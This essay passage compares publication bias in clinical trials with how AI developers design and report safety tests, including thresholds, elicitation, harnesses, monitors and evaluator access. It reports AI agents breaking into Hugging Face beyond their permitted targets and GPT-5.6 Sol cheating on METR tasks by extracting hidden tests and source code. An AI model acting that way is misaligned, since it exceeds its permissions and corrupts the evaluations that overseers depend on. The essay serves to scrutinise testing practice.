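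The figure of 58 out of 67 overstates the problem for main outcomes, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. Only 13 trials left out a main outcome entirely. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which rejected every letter, had correctly reported 27 of its 28 main outcomes. The team did not try to judge whether any of the changes made a product look better. The project does show that prominent journals published undisclosed changes and often refused to correct them when notified.

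### Large heart trials before and after registration

A much-cited study, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), suggests that registration can greatly reduce how often trials report a benefit. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

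Kaplan and Irvin's explanation is that researchers could once measure many things and call the most successful one the main outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to call those measures the main outcome, about half of the later trials would have looked like successes, close to the earlier rate.

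Hidden failures are unlikely to explain the difference, because the institute's large trials nearly always reach publication. Comparators don't explain it either, since about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. Another possibility is that the later trials had harder endpoints. A rough sorting of the published list of trials shows that they did, but also that the success rate fell within each type:

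| Main outcome | Benefit, published before 2000 | Benefit, published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Events such as death, heart attack or stroke | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Measurements such as blood pressure or artery width | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

Registration may not explain this pattern, because it began for all the trials at the same time, and other changes around 2000 could have had the same effect. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running trials. Three of the earlier successes had death from any cause as their main outcome, a well-known measure that researchers are unlikely to have picked for convenience. Some of the earlier trials may have succeeded because researchers tested the most promising treatments first.

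ClinicalTrials.gov also opened too late for most of the later trials to register before they began. It opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before then. They may well have registered before anyone knew the results, so registration could have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it couldn't have affected their original choice of outcomes.

Kaplan and Irvin accept that their data can't show cause and effect. A later, broader study, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Very large trials therefore often find no clear benefit, but Kaplan and Irvin's 8% is still unusually low. It is reasonable to think registration contributed to the fall, but these trials can't show how much.

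Of the 25 later trials, 23 had some industry funding or free drugs from a company, yet only two of the 25 succeeded. Industry support did not guarantee favourable results in trials that a public body oversaw and that declared their outcomes before publication.

### Laws on posting results

Registration shows that a trial exists but not what it found. A 2007 US law therefore requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completing the main measurements, whether or not a journal publishes them. Sponsors that don't can be fined more than $10,000 a day.

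In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were legally due by September 2019. Sponsors had met the deadline for 41% of these trials and had posted results, on time or late, for 64%. The government had done little to enforce the law. Turner and colleagues cite a tracking website's figure of more than $5 billion in uncollected fines by about 2021.

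The European Union has asked sponsors since 2014 to post summary results on its register, usually within a year of a trial's end. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, found that only half of the 7,274 trials due to report had posted results. The Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in January 2022 and has covered all ongoing trials since January 2025, makes posting these results a legal duty and also requires a summary for the public.

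Companies did far better at posting results than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. In the European study, companies had posted results for 68% of their trials and non-commercial sponsors for 11%. In the American study, the odds of posting on time were three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and the US government. Large companies have departments that deal with regulators and deadlines, while a university may leave the job to a researcher whose grant has run out.

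These compliance figures count against the simple view that companies hide results and universities share them, but they don't distinguish late posting from selective posting. If a university neglects its successes and failures equally, doctors lose information but no product gains an advantage. A company that posts 68% of its results could still create a serious bias if the other 32% were mostly failures.

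Posting results on the register also doesn't determine what the journal article reports. A company can enter the failed main outcome on the register, where researchers will find it, and still focus on something else in the article, which is what most doctors will read.

### Access to regulators' files

Regulators' files can expose both missing trials and switched outcomes, as the antidepressant studies show. The FDA now publishes its reviews of many approved drugs online, but Turner's team had to get the reviews of the eight oldest antidepressants from colleagues who had requested them under freedom-of-information law. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency began a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications. It suspended the policy in 2018 and began resuming it in 2023.

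Such files may not include trials that a company ran after approval. They also tend to become public only after the regulator decides, so they can correct the record but rarely stop a misleading article from appearing.

A court or prosecutor can sometimes get a company to disclose more. After the New York lawsuit, GlaxoSmithKline had to post the results of all its trials online. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues could then analyse a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials, published and unpublished, in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014).

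Journals could also decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results. Under a system called Registered Reports, editors and reviewers judge the study's question and methods before it begins, then provisionally accept or reject the article. This removes an editor's temptation to prefer positive results and gives the authors a public plan to follow. More than 300 journals offered the system by late 2021, but Turner and colleagues say the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it. A company whose trial failed could still decline to submit the finished article, so the system would work best alongside an enforced law that requires posting results.

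## AI safety testing: choices made before the results exist

AI developers also test their own products. Before releasing a model, they check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it does harmful things unprompted, such as deceiving users. A developer that hopes to release a model usually wants its safety tests to find a small effect, while a drug company wants its trial to find a large one, so some of the choices that would help the developer are the opposite of those that help a drug company.

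Anthropic described its testing procedure in the June 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Staff test several snapshots of the model during training. Some tests are automated tasks that produce a score. In others, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model, or people attempt a task with it while a control group works without it. Anthropic's specialists then write up the findings, and a designated employee decides how they affect the company's view of the risk. Outside organisations contribute, but Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

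Under a results firewall, the results would go first to an independent body. Staff with a stake in the release would not see them until that body had acted on them, perhaps by clearing the model or by demanding stronger safeguards. Suppose this works perfectly. The developer then can't cut a test short because the model is proving dangerous, swap in another snapshot because the first did badly, or redefine "dangerous" because the model has just met the definition. It would need the results to do any of that, but not to make these choices:

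| Choice | What could make the model look safer |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Comparing it with another recent model instead of with no AI at all |
| Threshold | Setting the danger level higher |
| Tasks | Testing skills that the model lacks, or that matter little to the danger |
| Version | Testing an early version, or one with its safeguards on |
| Elicitation | Giving the model little time, few attempts or no tools |
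| Outside testers | Giving them a short visit and limited access |

The developer also has a good idea of what to expect, because it has already tested its earlier models.

### The baseline

Suppose 20 of every 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task using only the internet. A developer decides that a model is too risky if it raises that number by more than ten. Its first model raises it to 26, and each later model adds another six. If the developer compares each model with its predecessor, all of them pass. With the fifth model, 50 of every 100 novices succeed, 30 more than with the internet alone.

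A rival's model can serve as the baseline in the same way. OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI would do so only if this did not increase overall risk.

Anthropic made a similar change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe.

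This argument has some force, because if a dangerous model is already freely available, holding back a similar one may prevent very little harm. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody is responsible for the total harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) partly addresses this. The company must still analyse the absolute risk from its models, and its board and a separate trust must approve any decision that depends heavily on comparison with rivals. For one threshold, a footnote also suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date prevents the gradual drift in the invented example.

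In one trial of Mythos 5, Anthropic used the strictest of the common baselines, a control group with only internet access. Seven chemists with PhDs worked on a weapons-related problem with the model, and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant help from the model. But with three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the comparison a great deal. A developer also chooses the size of a trial in advance, and a small trial works in its favor if it treats the lack of a significant difference as reassurance.

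### Who writes the danger levels

A threshold is the level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. The developer writes it and can rewrite it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that system in February 2026, and Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. These are the February and July definitions of the danger level for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons:

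| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | It "significantly" helps people make and use a weapon | It can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
| Possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

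The newer definition requires the model to give more help but covers less extreme harm. Anthropic changed the definition on 26 May, in version 3.3, and said the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The next month, it judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the new definition, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

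That sounds like significant help, so Mythos 5 may have met the first part of the February definition. It is less clear whether the model met the part about harm far beyond COVID-19, so the new wording may or may not have changed the verdict. Anthropic restricted the public version's help with advanced biology anyway. The old wording was vague, and there are good reasons to replace "significantly" with something testers can check.

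The dates alone can't show whether the people who drafted the new definition knew how Mythos 5 was doing. With a firewall, outsiders could be sure the drafters didn't know. But the drafters would still have known the results for earlier models, including Mythos Preview, which was nearly as capable in several tests. They could have used those results to predict roughly how Mythos 5 would perform.

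The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed too. In February, Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The July version clarifies that steady or slowing overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old speed but AI tools keep it at full speed, the tools have doubled the rate, yet this is not dramatic acceleration under this part of the definition. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady trend is little evidence of that. A model that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost would still meet the threshold.

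Anthropic must also get an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A narrower definition of the threshold can therefore delay compulsory review as well as stronger safeguards.

Anthropic publishes each version of the policy with a list of changes, which its board has to approve. Like trial registration, this makes changes visible but does not prevent them.

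### Tasks that stand in for the danger

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people release a deadly virus, so testers use safer tasks that need some of the same skills. These tasks serve as a surrogate endpoint, and the result depends on which skills they cover.

Two exercises with Mythos 5 gave different impressions of its abilities. In one, teams of one biologist and one AI specialist had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists, which suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise. Anthropic called this result the strongest sign in any single test that the model might be near the threshold for new weapons. In the other exercise, five teams developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps.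 A developer that ran only the second exercise would have published a more reassuring system card without hiding anything.

A test's result also depends on where the developer sets the threshold for concern. One automated task tests whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic set its lower threshold at success with all ten viruses in the test, and Mythos 5 succeeded with two. A model that succeeded with nine would also have fallen short, though a higher threshold covers a model that gets past every screening method for even one virus. On another task, planning a long piece of virology work, the threshold was 0.80 and Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Anthropic attributed the low score partly to shorter answers that skipped steps, and did not take it as a sign that the model was less dangerous.

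A poor set of tasks can also exaggerate the danger. Models answer written questions about viruses better than many experts do, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological tests under- or overestimate the risk. Studies of how AI affects weapons work are rare, expensive and legally difficult. Most tests cover one AI tool at a time, although an attacker could combine several.

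### Which version, and how hard to push it

A model changes throughout training, and its public version often has extra safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous questions. Testing with these safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get, while testing with them off shows what someone could get by stealing the model or finding a way around the blocks. Both are worth knowing, but the first test will usually make the model look much safer.

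Anthropic released the June model in both forms, Fable 5 with the extra safeguards and Mythos 5 without them, and stated which form it had used in each test. It did the same with their successors, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September. For most of the biological tests with human participants, it used an earlier version of Mythos 5 and removed its training to refuse harmful requests. Removing that training made the tests stricter, since a refusal could not hide an ability. Using an earlier version could have made them more lenient if later training had made the model more capable. Anthropic did not compare the earlier and final versions directly but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. Trials with people take time, so testers have good reason to start before the final version is ready.

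Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. It is much like a drug's dose, except that an AI developer gains by using too little of it on its own product. If a model solves a dangerous problem in one of every ten attempts on average, a tester who lets it try once has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and an attacker who can recognise a good answer needs only one.

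More time and background material also help. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5 normally had two hours of computer time. When Anthropic gave it up to 24 hours and reports on eight earlier attempts by another model, it improved on every measure except one, where the effect was marginal or negative. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

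A developer could decide beforehand how much effort to put into elicitation, as a trial sets a drug's dose. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for devoting 1% of a model's computing power to elicitation. In 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, because specific methods can quickly become outdated. It also admitted that some of its recent tests had left out basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low.

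The general requirement is more sensible but harder to check, because the developer decides how much effort an attacker would make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point because it listed several elicitation methods but did not show that they would match what real attackers might do. Even a thorough search can miss something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

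### Outside testers

A developer that invites outsiders to do the testing still decides whom to invite, for how long and with what access. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published the areas it wanted outside assessors to examine (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

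ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive material including training data, source code, monitoring systems and versions of the model from during training, depending on what each needs. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. He considers all four organisations good choices but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

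Mother Jones' more critical *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the assessors speak to. Apollo may not get information that OpenAI considers too sensitive or technically infeasible to provide. OpenAI has also acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. A company may have good security reasons for such limits, but the limits also determine what even independent assessors can discover.

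Time matters for the same reason. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, testers with time to check 100 tasks have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while those with time to check 3,000 have a 95% chance. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to investigate, and only two at first. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

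### A randomised trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help in a physical laboratory, using the methods of a clinical trial. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic code, using harmless materials.

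The trial's own firewall kept the investigators, assessors and analysts from knowing who was in which group until they had finished the analysis plan and written the code for it. They changed some rules during the trial. For instance, after the laboratory work had ended but while they were still blinded, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it.

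The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The same trial gives other answers if one looks at other measures:

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | p = 0.759 |
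| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, participants with full attendance or close to it | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.4 times as likely with AI (0.74 to 2.62) |

People in the AI group were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. If the team had chosen growing cells as the primary endpoint, the trial would have come close to finding that AI helps novices. The estimate of 1.4 is the most informative for a typical task because it uses the most data, but the researchers devised the analysis behind it after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate is compatible with AI being somewhat unhelpful or more than doubling the success rate.

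The primary endpoint was so difficult that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With only five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Someone who wanted to report no significant effect could therefore choose a very hard endpoint, though the researchers say pilot tests and expert advice had led them to expect far more successes.

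The choice of comparator probably worked in the other direction. The internet group could not use any AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The difference between the groups would probably have been smaller if the internet group had been able to use an older model, and it might have been larger if that group had only had textbooks. The participants also couldn't ask other people for help, though a novice outside the trial might have an experienced friend.

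Elicitation was modest. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not have helped, but better training might have.

The models used in the trial are now old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026 and warned against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. A developer that cited it as evidence that a model from late 2026 is safe would be relying on a test of a much earlier version.

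The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, funded the study along with two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design or conduct of the study. They also thank employees of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for help with the design and operations. So developers had some opportunity to influence the choice of endpoint, the training and the comparator before anyone had results. Nothing in the paper suggests that they used it to make AI look safer, and two of the main choices made it easier for AI to show an effect. The control group had no AI, and the models ran without the software that normally blocks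 dangerous requests.

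## AI safety testing: choices made once results exist

A results firewall would be most useful against a developer that reacts to scores as they arrive. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that does something dangerous in more than 1% of tasks. It plans to test a new model on 1,000 tasks, and the model's true rate is 2%. If the company runs the whole test, the model has about a 1% chance of staying within the limit. But the model has a 36% chance of doing nothing dangerous in the first 50 tasks, and a company watching the scores could stop there and report that it found no dangerous behavior.

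The company could also adjust the model slightly and test it again, though a firewall would prevent this too. If every version is equally dangerous and has a one in ten chance of passing by luck, five attempts give a 41% chance of at least one pass.

An AI developer can and should repair a model that fails a safety test, whereas a company can't repair a drug in the middle of a trial. To repair the model, the developer needs to know what went wrong. The independent body could describe the failure and then test the repaired model on new tasks. If the developer sees the original tasks, it may train the model to pass them without making it any safer on other tasks.

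OpenAI built a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done this 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. That is a large improvement if OpenAI kept the test out of Astra's training and ran both models without safeguards. Otherwise, the comparison is much weaker.

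Eventually the developer has to get the results, as a drug company does at unblinding. After that, a firewall can't stop the developer from choosing how to score the results or which ones to publish.

### Three scores from one set of runs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by "time horizon". Its testers give a model software tasks and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run.

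In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic software. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests used for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depends on what one does with such attempts:

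| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if testers exclude the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

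Each rule can be defended. METR's standard rule measures what the model achieves within the limits of the task. Counting cheating as success makes some sense if the concern is that a model could break into computer systems, because getting around rules is part of that danger. But it also credits the model with programming work it never did. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating has the same weakness as leaving out patients who stop taking a drug, though it sounds neutral. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do, the remaining tasks are the ones it finds easier. In METR's test, this rule also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

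METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. The test was already near its upper limit, since according to The Decoder only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR relied more on OpenAI's results.

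A developer with the same records could put 11 hours in its safety report and 270 hours in its advertising, and neither figure would be false. It could prevent this by committing to a scoring rule before the first run. The result could still depend on the wording of the instructions, which METR thinks affects how often a model cheats.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

A model needs a harness, which is software that presents the task, passes on the model's actions and decides what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 tests capability, not safety. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve.

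Astra's best score was 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% on a second harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness.

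ARC Prize argues that the standard harness compares all companies' models under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. A safety tester usually needs the second kind of result, since an attacker will use whatever features are available. ARC Prize now reports both kinds, with labels.

Labels can get lost when results are repeated, though. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also repeated, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

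Sol's score rose with a change of harness before Astra's did. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how Sol's low scores in July puzzled the company. OpenAI reran the test with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations, and the scores tripled. Rerunning the test was reasonable and probably gave a better picture of the model.

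A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous abilities than a high one, because it hopes for a low score. If it looks for faults only when a result disappoints it, it will correct the errors that make its models look weak or dangerous and keep those that make them look safe. This can happen without any intent to mislead, even though each correction makes a test more accurate. A fixed rule, such as checking the set-up after every test whatever the score, would remove most of this bias.

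### Claude grades Claude's work

Some test results have to be judged, and developers increasingly use their own models to do this. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working alone). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

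According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at level 4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% was at level 3 or above. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that Anthropic sampled 20% of activities each week in July and that a Claude-based agent classified 15,000 tasks.

The result depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between "close direction" and "supervision". If about 65% of the work was graded level 3 and one in ten of those tasks belonged at level 4, the true figure for level 4 would be about 32% instead of 26%. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a low figure would reassure people who fear that AI development is getting out of control, while a high one might impress investors.

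Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Outsiders could check the grading with fairly little effort. If they regraded a random 400 of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, they could estimate the rate of disagreement to within about five percentage points.

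Figures that bear more directly on safety have the same problem. Mint reports that Anthropic's automated monitor reviewed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything harmful, but a monitor that missed nine harmful actions out of ten would also block very few. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. People could estimate what the software misses by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

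### The best of 27 versions

A developer may test many versions of a model and publish the score of only one. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores and ranks the models. The scores measure what users like, not safety, but choosing which score to publish could distort a safety test in the same way.

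*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had been testing several private variants of their models at once on Chatbot Arena and could withhold the scores they didn't want. Meta had 27 variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. To see whether submitting several variants could get a company a higher score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

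The two identical copies differed only by chance, and a company with many variants can benefit from chance. The margin of error on those scores was about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score two standard errors too high, or about 22 points. According to Stanford HAI (2026), first-placed Anthropic led fourth-placed OpenAI by 22 points in March 2026. Luck matters less as a model collects more votes, because the margin of error shrinks.

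Singh and colleagues estimate a larger gain because their simulated variants also differ in quality. The paper puts that gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, so its size is unclear. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a rival of the companies they criticised, and they disclose that Cohere had models on the site.

The site's organisers replied that any company could submit more models, so one company's heavier use of testing was not unfair to the rest. This addresses the complaint about access, though Singh and colleagues say that only some companies seemed to know about private testing. Equal access would not fix the statistical problem, because the winning score would be too high even if every company had 27 attempts.

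Choosing the best of several versions is also a normal part of building a model. A developer that tested 27 versions for dangerous behaviour and released the one that did best would be acting sensibly, but publishing the score that won the selection would be a mistake because part of it is luck. Testing the chosen version again on new tasks would give a fair score. A firewall could also remove the advantage from luck if the developer had to name its release version before seeing any results.

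### What stays out of the published report

A developer can also publish its safety results late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives two examples from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both, along with other companies, had promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models, though some people argued that the reports did not have to appear on release day.

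A missing test in a long system card is much harder to notice than a missing system card. Even a detailed report can have gaps in its argument. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. One reason was a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the level of risk. Another was that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it, a criticism METR repeated in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

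The choice of models can also change the conclusion. Later in 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, it estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is well within the estimates' uncertainty, but only someone with access to the unreleased models could have made METR's estimate.

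In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had said it did not believe they had. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

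METR's own estimate could also be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of earlier years, so a figure close to two does not by itself show that the models passed it. METR's researchers don't all describe the situation the same way. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying it looks as if Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

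### Who can stop an outsider from publishing

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change any conclusions or soften its tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". METR had accepted similar terms for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

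Such a right can affect what the public learns even if the company never uses it. An evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, and readers can't tell whether a mild report reflects a safe model or a cautious evaluator. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access, and they also give it free use of their models.

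Anthropic has since offered better terms to some evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access in October 2026. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact some information. Six people at METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, have access much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

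Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

METR's 11-week investigation of AI R&D at Anthropic began under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers say that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. One of those conclusions was that AI probably accounts for about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind that number.

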